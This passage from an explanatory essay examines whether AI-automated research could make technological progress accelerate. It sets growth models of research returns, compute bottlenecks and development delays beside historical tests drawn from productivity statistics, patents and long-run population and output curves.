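If AI can do half the tasks and only becomes more efficient at them, people can concentrate on the other half, but research can't exceed four times its original level however cheap AI labour becomes. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities that improve slowly end up limiting the whole. Once research effort approaches that limit, it stops growing, and progress slows as new ideas get harder to find.

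When AI learns new tasks but the AI workforce doesn't grow, the same workforce covers more work and the laboratory moves down a column of the table. If the chips can supply only as much labour as the human staff, research can at most double, even when AI can do almost everything. Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth, which semi-endogenous models need for lasting exponential growth.

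For self-reinforcing growth, both have to keep improving. Let η be the percentage rise in efficiency, and μ the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do, when the technology level rises by 1%. In the long run, ε equals the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ), so

κ = λ · min(η, μ/(1−σ)) − β

With λ = 1, β = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, an explosion requires η above 0.8 and μ above 0.4. If η is 1.2 and μ is 0.3, the smaller term is 0.6 and κ is −0.2. An analyst who looked only at efficiency would calculate κ as +0.4 and predict an explosion.

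In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do never quite reaches zero. An explosion is still possible without full automation, but only if that share shrinks fast enough. If AI could do every task, only the efficiency condition would remain, which is essentially Eth and Davidson's condition.

Under Tadepalli's unusual definitions, an AI system that writes better code at the same cost becomes more efficient, not more capable, because he treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task. He also has no direct data on the share of research tasks that AI can do, so he infers its growth from METR's time horizons and an assumed distribution of task lengths. In his calibration, efficiency usually grows more slowly than this share. Cunningham and colleagues need fewer assumptions because they would measure the overall response of research effort directly, but laboratories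 have published little of the data this requires.

### Experiments and crowded research

The chips in Tadepalli's model only run automated researchers. Real laboratories also need chips to test the researchers' ideas, and a fixed supply of chips for experiments could stop the loop. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, a laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips gets no extra research done.

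The outcome depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If it can't replace them well, ε falls towards zero as AI labour becomes abundant, κ approaches −β, and progress can't keep accelerating however high r is. In an intermediate case that economists often use, ε equals labour's share of research spending. If that share is one half, r has to be above 2 for progress to keep accelerating. If thinking can easily replace experiments, ε approaches 1 and the condition returns to r above 1.

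In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of research labour and computing power to try to measure how easily one can replace the other. Tadepalli notes that their estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The available estimates therefore leave open whether the feedback loop would stall for lack of experiments or hardly need more of them.

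Forethought argues that the bottleneck may be weaker because better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. If AI labour and the number of useful experiments both double whenever efficiency doubles, research effort doubles as well, and ε is 1 even when neither can replace the other. This argument depends on small experiments remaining informative. If researchers can judge an idea only by training a model with as much computing power as the largest existing models used, a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed number of tests, however efficient the algorithms are.

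It may also be impossible to keep dividing research among more workers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual assumption that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If λ stays at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 63 times faster, but λ could decline as research gets more crowded. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while β stays at 0.5 and ε at 1, κ changes from +0.1 to −0.2. Data from a period when laboratories employed hundreds or thousands of people might not show such a decline, because it might not begin until they employ the equivalent of millions. The Epoch AI article still concludes that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

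### Delays in the loop

An improvement speeds up research only after a laboratory has tested it, built it into a new system and put that system to work. Burtsev models this delay by giving a hypothetical laboratory a small extra improvement and tracking its lead over the path it would otherwise have taken. The lead grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

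However much research the laboratory does, the delay keeps the lead's continuous growth rate at or below ln(ℛ)/τ, where ℛ is the reproduction number and τ is the length of the delay. With ℛ = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the lead can grow by at most 50% every six months. More staff or chips can bring the laboratory closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay or a higher ℛ can raise it.

Near the threshold, growth of the lead is much harder to notice. For a technology that improves 2.7-fold every year, with β = 0.5, a half-year delay and a reproduction number of 1.1, Burtsev's equation implies that the lead grows by only about 4% a year and takes almost 18 years to double. Feedback can save years even below the threshold. In one of his illustrative simulations, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, but feedback shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to about 21.

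Burtsev also allows progress to get harder more quickly as a research approach nears its limits. The reproduction number can then rise above 1, stay there for a while and fall below it again. The laboratory keeps the capability it gained, but the acceleration ends. A new architecture could allow more improvement and start another episode.

The length of the cycle matters even more in Ord's model, which advances in separate steps. As explained in the first section, any minimum generation time rules out infinite capability at a finite date. Ord expects a minimum because the fast loops cover only a small part of AI development. A system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving pretraining, the initial training on a large body of data, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades.

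If each generation still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth accelerates until generations reach their minimum length, then continues exponentially at the faster rate. Suppose that every generation improves capability by 50%, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. Without a minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. With a minimum of three months, the generation time stops shrinking after about four years, and capability then grows about fivefold a year, up from 50% a year at the start. An analyst who had fitted a hyperbola to the early data might expect infinite capability at five years, but it would be about 86 times its starting level.

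Ord finds this course quite plausible and expects growth to flatten eventually as capability approaches a ceiling. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic that algorithmic improvements could keep shortening training runs. Ord replies that these improvements would also reach a limit at some point. The two views predict the same curve as long as generation times are still falling.

### Patterns to look for in the data

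If the number of people and the supply of chips stay fixed, the models predict different paths for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

| Case | Growth rate | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, r above 1 (Forethought) | Jumps, then keeps rising | Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last |
| Full automation, r below 1 (Forethought) | Jumps, then declines | Each doubling takes longer, although AI labour keeps growing |
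| Narrow acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | Rises | Scores bend upwards on easily checked tasks but not on others |
| Growth spurt (Cunningham and colleagues) | Rises, then falls | Unimproved parts of the process account for more and more of the cost |
| Linked technologies (Davidson and colleagues) | Rises | Progress in chips and other linked fields accelerates too |
| Capability improves too slowly (Tadepalli) | Eventually falls | AI labour is cheap, but people are overloaded with the remaining tasks |
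| Efficiency improves too slowly (Tadepalli) | Eventually falls | AI can do nearly every task, but laboratories can't run enough copies |
| Scarce experimental chips | Eventually falls | Untested ideas pile up |
| Weak feedback with a delay (Burtsev) | Barely rises at first | Small improvements lead to slightly larger ones in later cycles |
| Minimum generation time (Ord) | Rises, then levels off | The time between generations stops shrinking |

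Several of these cases begin with the same upward bend, so the growth rate alone wouldn't identify the model. In practice, laboratories also keep adding people and chips. If gX is the growth rate of research effort from these outside additions, the previous section's rule for the growth rate becomes

d ln g/dt = κ·g + λ·gX

Suppose technology is growing at a continuous rate of 1.0 a year, κ is −0.2 and λ is 0.6. If people and chips add 0.33 a year (about 40% annually) to the growth of research effort, the two terms cancel and growth looks exponential. If they add 50% annually, growth accelerates even though the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

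## Tests on historical records of invention and productivity

Economists have tested the growth models behind this debate on national growth statistics, which go back more than a century, much further than any record of AI progress. Most of the tests concern β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher β is, the stronger the feedback from AI research has to be for progress to reinforce itself.

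### A century of steady growth

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) begins by fitting a straight line to US output per person from 1880 to 1929, on a logarithmic scale, and extending it to 1987. This forecast of 1987 output per person is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year up to 1929 and 1.75% from then until 1987, even though by the end the country employed far more scientists and its people spent longer in school.

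Jones then tested this steadiness formally. One of his tests was for a unit root, which would mean that shocks to the growth rate never fade. If growth is normally 2% and jumps to 5%, a unit root makes 5% the best forecast for every later year until another shock. If growth is stationary, it drifts back towards 2%. The null hypothesis is a unit root, so rejecting it is evidence for steady growth. Jones estimated that about a quarter of a shock remains after a year, so the jump of three percentage points would shrink to 0.7 after one year and to less than 0.2 after two.

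His four tests of US growth from 1880 to 1987 all point the same way:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend | Growth neither speeds up nor slows down | A rise of 0.013 percentage points per decade | Null stands |
| Unit root | Shocks to growth never fade | About a quarter survives to the next year | Null fails |
| Jump at an unknown date | Average growth never moved to a new level | The likeliest jump, in 1933, is no bigger than noise could produce | Null stands |
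| Comparison of periods | Average growth was the same in 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 | A difference of 0.10 percentage points | Null stands |

The results are less precise than the straight line suggests. For the comparison of periods, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so the data are compatible with the growth rate having doubled. Output per person roughly tripled between the middle of 1880–1929 and the middle of 1950–1987. Under weak self-reinforcement (κ = 0.1), that would have raised the growth rate by about 12%, from 1.8% to 2.0% a year, which is too small a change to distinguish from none even with more than a century of American data.

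Jones also examined fourteen other rich countries from 1900 to 1987. He could reject a unit root in all of them, but six grew faster after the Second World War than they had before 1930. Japan's average growth was about four percentage points higher after the war, though it fell by 0.18 points a year between 1950 and 1988. He suggested that the war had destroyed so much equipment that new investment brought unusually high returns until the recovery was complete. An analyst looking at Japan in the late 1950s could easily have mistaken this recovery for a permanent acceleration.

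### More research without faster growth

Steady growth is more informative when something that should have changed it has changed a lot. If a model correctly implies that a lasting rise in some input permanently raises the growth rate, and growth has stayed steady, then either the input has had no lasting rise or something else has cancelled its effect. Jones applied this reasoning to investment and to research.

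In some growth models, investment in machines and skills has no diminishing returns, so a country that invests a larger share of its income grows faster forever. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, spending on equipment rose from 4–5% of output to more than 7% in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, yet growth didn't speed up. Jones estimated that a lasting increase of one percentage point in the investment share speeds up growth for at most eight to ten years and leaves output only about 1% higher. With a shorter record, researchers could mistake this one-off gain for a change of growth regime.

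The evidence on research is stronger. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. In Romer's model, with β = 0 and λ = 1, five times as many researchers should produce five times the growth rate. Jones compared researcher numbers with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital. That growth had no clear trend in the United States and Germany, and it declined in France and Japan. The missing effect is so large that wide confidence intervals matter little. Pooling the countries to account for their borrowing each other's ideas doesn't remove the contradiction, because research staff rose in all four.

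This rules out Romer's version of the model, but it doesn't show why that version fails. Ideas may get harder to find, as in the revised model Jones proposed the same year, or the extra researchers may have spread out over more products or contributed very little.

Steady growth also doesn't show that an economy has reached a balanced growth path. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) puts US growth at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994, and calls a constant trend only an approximation. *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) reports that Jones's model attributes about 80% of American growth in the second half of the twentieth century to temporary factors, such as rising education and a rising share of people in research. If that is right, growth was steady largely because one-off gains happened to arrive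 at an even pace.

Luintel and Pourpourides (2026), in *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*, raise a statistical problem with regressions of growth on the amount of research. Growth rates fluctuate around an average, while research staff and spending trend upwards for decades, so such regressions can produce spurious estimates. Luintel and Pourpourides therefore include both research staff and research capital spending. These share a long-run trend, so a combination of them can fluctuate around an average, as growth does.

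They couldn't reject the null hypothesis that the scale of research has no effect on growth in 19 rich countries between 1965 and 2016, but they could reject it for 26 emerging economies between 1988 and 2016. They conclude that more research raises the growth rate while a country is approaching its balanced growth path, and that the effect disappears as the country reaches that path. The emerging-economy result is somewhat fragile. When they leave out China and India, the estimated effect of research staff on income growth falls from 0.045 to 0.014, which is less than its standard error of 0.019, although they still report a significant scale effect. Emerging economies can also grow by adopting foreign technology, and the data on their research staff may partly reflect how well they do that.

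### Harder ideas or more products

Ha and Howitt tested whether semi-endogenous or Schumpeterian models better explain the American record. The number of researchers in the leading economies has kept rising since 1953, but its growth rate has fallen by more than two thirds. If ideas get harder to find, as semi-endogenous models assume, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, but it hadn't by 2000. In Schumpeterian models, productivity growth can hold steady as long as a country keeps spending the same share of its output on research, and the American share stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% from 1957 to 2000.

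They test formally for cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each can drift anywhere, but some fixed combination of them keeps returning to the same level. For example, petrol prices in neighbouring towns may both end up far from where they started, but the gap between them stays small because drivers would otherwise fill up in the cheaper town. The usual null hypothesis is that no such combination exists.

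Each theory implies a different combination. The growth law can be written as

ln g = ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln R

If β is positive and the growth rate g is stationary, λ·ln R − β·ln A must be stationary too, so research effort and technology should be cointegrated. In the Schumpeterian models, research spending and total output should be cointegrated instead, and their ratio should keep returning to the same level. Ha and Howitt found strong evidence for the Schumpeterian relation and none for the semi-endogenous one. They also fitted both theories to part of the record, where the two did about equally well, and used them to forecast the rest. The semi-endogenous forecasts were much worse because they always predicted a slowdown that didn't happen.

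A stable research share is weaker evidence for β = 0 than it looks, because semi-endogenous models also have a constant research share on a balanced path. Both theories therefore allow the relation that Ha and Howitt found. Their failure to find the other relation is stronger evidence, but it comes from only about fifty years of data, and these tests have little power in samples that short.

The slowdown may also need more time to appear. Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year and research effort by 6%, and then effort growth suddenly drops to 2%. With λ = 1 and β = 3, productivity growth falls below 1% within forty years. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, it falls only to 1.7% in that time, which would be hard to see in noisy annual figures. In both cases r is one third and productivity growth eventually falls to 0.67%. So the American record is better evidence against a large β than against a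 small one.

Later results conflict with each other. Jakob Madsen (2008) favoured the Schumpeterian models on international data, and Madsen, James Ang and Rajabrata Banerjee (2010) did so again on British data from 1620 to 2006. Peter Kruse-Andersen (2017) put both theories into one model, fitted it to US data from 1953 to 2014 and favoured the semi-endogenous theory. His result may differ from Ha and Howitt's partly because their data ended during the productivity boom of the 1990s, before US productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

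Estimates of the exponents don't settle the dispute either. Ha and Howitt cite a study covering 41 countries from 1981 to 1997 that estimated β at almost exactly zero. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One found a weakly positive β, and the other found λ well below 1. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether β is zero or slightly above it. This makes predictions about AI difficult, because small differences in β near zero change r = λ/β enormously.

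Even a β of zero wouldn't guarantee that AI research accelerates. In a Schumpeterian model, the growth rate would stay the same if the number of separate research problems grew as fast as AI labour.

### Measuring research productivity directly

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb took a more direct approach in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. Romer's model implies that research productivity is constant.

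Moore's law is their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. For the US economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has roughly halved, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41.

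The chip figures help answer the Schumpeterian objection because they track one kind of product instead of a growing range of products. Crowding among researchers can't explain the figures on its own. If β were zero and λ were 0.5, an 18-fold increase in effort would have made chips improve about four times as fast. The rate of improvement stayed constant, so either β is positive or λ is zero and the additional research had no effect.

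Growth can be self-reinforcing even when research productivity falls, as it has both in chip research and across the whole economy. Effort in chip research grew by about 7% a year and chip density by 35%, and dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5. The same method gives roughly one third for the whole economy. If AI did all the research and ε were 1, an r of 5 would be more than enough for progress to accelerate, while one third would be far too low.

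These ratios depend on accurate figures for research effort, and Erdil and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure effort well. Bloom and his co-authors considered many other technologies but dropped most of them because they couldn't match the research to the result. For example, they wanted to include the falling price of light, but didn't know how to add up the relevant research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They kept the cases they trusted most, so their sample may not be representative.

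Dividing research spending by the average wage to measure effort can also overstate the fall in research productivity. When a field expands, the people who join may be less productive than those already there. If so, the measure overstates the growth of real effort.

Output is easier to measure for chips than for an economy. Economists can't measure total factor productivity directly, so they calculate it as the growth that remains after they account for everything else. If they attribute more growth to education, or to a better allocation of workers and capital between firms, less remains for new ideas and the estimate of r is lower. Estimates for some countries, such as China, also depend on disputed official output figures.

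Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should, at a minimum, explain progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). They report that many measures fail this test. Research effort and technology both tend to rise smoothly, which makes it hard to tell whether the effort caused the progress.

### Feedback in eighteenth-century England

In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, Koschnick (2026) looks for the feedback itself rather than starting from growth rates. He tests an argument by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who traces modern growth to the eighteenth century, when knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to make things began to improve each other. For example, engineers such as John Smeaton tested physicists' predictions about waterwheels on working models, and their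 measurements corrected the theory. Traditional wheels were 30–40% efficient, and the new designs reached 60–80%.

Citations were too rare in this period to show who learned from whom, so Koschnick compares the content of texts instead. He uses about 286,000 titles printed between 1600 and 1800, along with brief descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. English title pages then averaged around 55 words and read like short abstracts. A language model trained on historical English turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists.

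His innovation index compares a text with its own field before and after it appeared. He takes the text's average similarity to the 20 closest texts of the next 20 years and divides it by the text's average similarity to the 20 closest earlier texts. If the similarities are 0.66 and 0.60, the index is 1.1. A value above 1 means the field moved towards the text. His spillover index measures borrowing between scientific and technical texts. It is high when a technical text is closer to recent science than similar earlier technical texts were. He calculates it the same way for scientific texts that drew on technical work.

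The null hypothesis is that, within the same field and year, texts that borrowed more were neither more nor less innovative. The table gives the change in the innovation index that went with a doubling of the spillover index:

| Period | Science to technical texts | Technical texts to science | Science to patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1720 | Negative | About zero | No estimate |
| 1720–1739 | Changing sign | About zero | About zero |
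| 1740–1759 | +8.8% | +9.5% | About zero |
| 1760–1779 | +10.6% | +8.3% | +9.4% |

The sample contains 784 patents from 1719 to 1779. It is limited to those years because the index needs about 20 years of other patents on either side. Borrowing from applied physics alone gives almost the same result for 1760–1779, an increase of 9.1%. The relation was strongest in industries such as engines, mining, metallurgy, glass and pottery. It was not significant in textiles, the industry most people associate with the Industrial Revolution.

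A general change in how people wrote could produce the same pattern, so Koschnick repeated the analysis with borrowing from poetry, drama, law and dozens of other subjects. For 1760–1779, none of the 45 comparison estimates was as large as the one for science and technology. This gives a p-value of 0.022, the lowest possible with 45 comparisons. He also had a modern language model rewrite every title in a plain style, and the estimates for the later decades remained positive.

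These checks make it unlikely that the result is due to chance or a general shift in style, but they don't show that borrowing caused innovation. Koschnick describes the estimates as associations. Able and well-connected authors might have read more widely and also written more influential books. Koschnick finds that Fellows of the Royal Society, England's leading scientific society, borrowed more from the other kind of knowledge, which fits both this explanation and his own.

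Another possibility is that technical writing was moving towards scientific subjects anyway. An early text on such a subject would then score highly on both indices because it resembled both existing science and later technical texts. Comparisons with poetry can't rule this out, and a plainer style wouldn't remove the effect, since the subject would stay the same.

The innovation index is also a noisy measure. Its correlation with later references to the same patents is 0.02 for 1720–1799, compared with 0.25 for modern American patents. The index measures influence, not merit, so a book that attacked an important new theory could score as highly as the theory itself. When Koschnick counts patents among the texts that others could borrow from, one of his estimates for 1760–1779 is no longer statistically significant.

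Even if all the estimates were causal, they would show that a loop existed but not whether it was strong enough to sustain acceleration. The index measures how closely texts resemble each other, and Koschnick notes that his coefficients don't measure how much knowledge people produced. His results support Mokyr's account of when science and technology became useful to each other, but they don't determine κ.

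### What patents and lists of inventions miss

Patent data go back centuries, but the meaning of a patent has changed with the law. Many English patents before 1700 were closer to grants of monopoly than to protection for a new invention, so Koschnick leaves them out. Applicants didn't have to describe their invention in writing until 1734. After that, the descriptions were kept in three separate offices, and a reader could find one only by knowing the patentee's name. Officials registered patents without checking whether the invention worked. In 1852 Parliament made patents much cheaper to obtain, and applications rose sharply. A series from 1620 to 2006, like the one Madsen, Ang and Banerjee used, spans all of these changes.

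Changes in patent law can distort the estimated returns to research. Suppose that real research effort and technology both grow by 2% a year, so r is 1. If the law becomes steadily more generous and patents grow by 4% a year, an economist who uses patents to measure effort will calculate an r of 0.5, and one who uses them to measure technology will calculate an r of 2. Erdil and colleagues point out that researchers use patents for both purposes.

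A simple count also treats every patent as equally valuable. Economists try to correct for this using each patent's citations or market value, but these two measures have a correlation of only 0.11 among modern American patents. International comparisons have the same problem. In the data that Luintel and Pourpourides use, Chinese residents filed 61% more patents a year on average than US residents, but this is weak evidence of which country produced more useful ideas. Patent counts also omit inventions that their owners kept secret.

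Later judgements of importance have their own bias. References to English patents from before 1740 are extremely rare, perhaps partly because there were so few technical publications in which to cite them. Historians' lists of great inventions are unreliable for the years just before they were compiled. Someone who compiled a list in 1900 knew which inventions of 1800 had lasted, but could only guess about those of the 1890s. Leaving out most of the recent inventions would create a false slowdown, and including too many would create a false boom. Koschnick avoids guessing by waiting 20 years before he rates a text, so his estimates stop 20 years before his records do.

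## Fitting accelerating curves to long histories

Most of the tests in the previous section cover about a century, during which growth in the richest countries was roughly steady. Over the past ten thousand years, however, growth in the world economy accelerated. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If one feedback loop caused both, we should be able to estimate its strength from the curve.

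One method is to regress the growth rate on the level. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population or economy raised to the power B, then plotting it against size on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope B. This exponent is the equivalent of κ for a whole population or economy, so zero means exponential growth and anything above zero means hyperbolic growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, puts the world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, growing by 0.0045% a year, and at 3.02 billion in 1960, growing by about 2% a year. The population became 755 times larger and its growth rate 448 times higher, which gives a B of about 0.92.

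The other method fits a hyperbola to the levels themselves. The analyst looks for the blow-up date that makes the data fall on a straight line when size is plotted against the time left before that date, with both on logarithmic scales. The line's slope is −1/B.

### The doomsday forecast of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used the second method in 1960 on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They suggested that people, unlike other species, can cooperate better against their environment as their population grows, because they communicate. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. The researchers' best fit had a B of about 1.01 and reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke.

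The typical gap between curve and data was only about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. For a while after 1960, the forecast turned out to be too cautious. This table compares their formula with Kremer's population figures:

| Decade | Yearly growth on the curve | Recorded growth | Curve at end of decade | Recorded population |
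|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |

Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). But population had risen so far above the curve that it was still ahead in 1987, when Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The curve overtook the real population only in the mid-1990s, well over a decade after population began growing more slowly than the curve. By the start of 2026 the curve had reached about 205 billion, roughly 25 times the actual population. Someone who tracks only levels can therefore miss a change of growth regime for a long time.

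The forecast failed because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. One common explanation is that modern technology rewards education, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. No one could have foreseen this decline from two thousand years of population totals, because for nearly all that time the world was too poor for it to happen.

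### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered only a loose reason for the hyperbola. Kremer built an economic model that predicts one. It assumes that land is fixed and that people multiply until income falls back to subsistence, so better technology increases the population rather than income per person. It also assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, and that anyone can use an invention. Doubling the population therefore doubles the growth rate of technology, which doubles the growth rate of the population. In this simplest version, B is exactly 1.

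If ideas get harder to find, B is lower. With λ = 1, Kremer's more general equation gives B = 1 − β × (land's share of income). He considers one third a generous estimate of land's share. With that share and β = 1, B is two thirds, so population growth can accelerate even while research productivity is falling, because each advance also increases the number of inventors. With β = 3, roughly the value estimated from recent American data, B drops to zero and growth is only exponential. But if capital also contributes to production and land's share is only a tenth, the same β gives a B of 0.7. We therefore can't determine from the theory alone whether ancient growth was hyperbolic.

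Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC. He regressed the growth rate between each pair of dates on the population at the earlier date. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11, and another version of the regression gave 1.03. Both are near the predicted value of 1, though the data for the first estimate stop just before growth began to fall.

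He also compared societies that had no contact with one another for thousands of years, such as those of the Americas and Australia. Those that started with more people went on to have faster growth in both technology and population. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single curve. But there were very few such societies, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals they could domesticate.

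### Roodman's random history

A plague that kills a third of the population leaves it smaller for generations, so the estimates for the next several dates all lie below a fitted curve for the same reason. Fitting a curve to population levels treats these deviations as independent, which makes the fit look more certain than it is. Kremer avoided much of this problem by predicting each change from the population just before it. But Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that Kremer's regression still adds a simple random error to each observed growth rate, whereas in a self-reinforcing process an early random gain also speeds up later growth.

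Roodman therefore built the randomness into the growth process. At every instant, the growth rate in his model is roughly

s·Y^B + δ + a random shock

where Y is world output, s measures how productively people reinvest it, and δ allows for decay. He borrowed the mathematics from models of share prices. Instead of one curve, the model gives a probability for every possible path of history, including paths where someone invents the wheel a thousand years earlier.

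Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950. They give a B of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the size of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, though he doesn't believe it as a forecast. He also shows that adding natural resources to a similar model can make output collapse instead of explode.

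The estimate of B depends on which observations he includes. Adding back the yearly data after 1950 lowers it from 0.55 to 0.43, perhaps because year-to-year booms and slumps mask the long-run tendency. Extending the series back to a million years BC instead raises it to 0.63 and moves the median blow-up date to 2041.

Observations shouldn't fall far from a good model's predictions too often. Roodman checked this by fitting the model only to the data before each date and seeing where the next observation fell in the range of predictions. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. If the model were right, three given observations in a row would all be above the 90th percentile about once in a thousand times. The four observations since 1990 were all low in the range of predictions.

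With B = 0.55, a blow-up 28 years after 2019 requires an underlying growth rate of about 6.5% a year, but world output grew by only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. When Roodman ended the same series in 2000, the median blow-up date was 2031. Adding the data through 2019 moved it to 2047.

A looser version of the theory fits the recent record better. Davidson argues that when birth rates fell in the leading economies from about 1880, extra output no longer produced extra people, which broke the loop that Kremer had described. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that idea-based growth models are therefore consistent with growth no longer accelerating. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means that a hyperbola fitted to the years before 1880 can't predict growth once part of the loop is missing.

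Davidson thinks AI could restore the loop if AI systems can do the work of the missing people. Erdil and Besiroglu show that such an economy can grow hyperbolically even when returns to research are low, because it also reinvests its output in machines. They use an r of 0.32, which Bloom and his co-authors estimated for the American economy. At that value, growth is hyperbolic if doubling all capital, including AI workers, raises output by more than about 60%. The software loop described earlier needs a higher r because its stock of chips is fixed.

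### How much of the ancient record is data

All these estimates depend on figures for periods when nobody counted the world's population. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Different authors' population figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because authors have often copied or adjusted one another's work.

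The output figures are even more indirect. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC, an estimate of bare subsistence. For the years before 1500, he fills the gaps between the few available estimates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think that European survivors became richer. For an earlier series, the economist Brad De Long inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship observed mainly between about 1850 and 1950. A smooth relation between growth and output in such a series may partly reflect the assumption used to build it.

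Small changes to the early data make a large difference to a simple estimate. If the calculation at the start of this section begins in 5000 BC instead of 10,000 BC, B falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The population in AD 1 also matters a great deal. With Kremer's figure of 170 million, average growth rises from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% between AD 1 and 1500. An error of 85 million is quite possible, and if the true figure was 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%.

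Roodman replies that his result holds despite such errors. He lowered all his output figures by their estimated uncertainty, and then raised them all by the same measure. Lowering them cuts the oldest figures by almost two thirds and hardly changes the modern ones. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median blow-up date stayed between 2043 and 2050. De Long's series gave a similar B. These checks show that the long-run acceleration doesn't depend on the exact ancient figures. They are less helpful for judging whether growth accelerated between AD 1 and 1500, because they shift neighbouring estimates in the same direction, which largely preserves the shape of the curve.

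### One curve or a few steps

That shape matters because a few abrupt changes can look like a hyperbola. For example, an economy might grow by 0.01% a year when its size is around 1, by 0.1% when its size is around 100 and by 1% when its size is around 10,000. Within each era, the growth rate does not depend on size, but a regression across the three eras still gives a B of exactly 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate.

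Hanson (2000) modelled world output roughly as a sum of exponential growth modes that took over from one another. Garfinkel thinks a simpler account, with a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, fits the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of gradual acceleration. If the modern rise in growth was a one-off event, there is no long trend to extrapolate.

A commenter on Garfinkel's essay agrees that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but denies that this favours a series of exponentials over Roodman's curve. The series has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, yet the commenter says it fits the relatively good data after 1500 very badly. In Kremer's figures, population growth does rise fairly gradually, from 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.45% in the late eighteenth and 1.8% in the 1950s.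 Another commenter replies that counting parameters shouldn't settle the matter, since many technologies and organisations seem to advance in bursts followed by plateaus.

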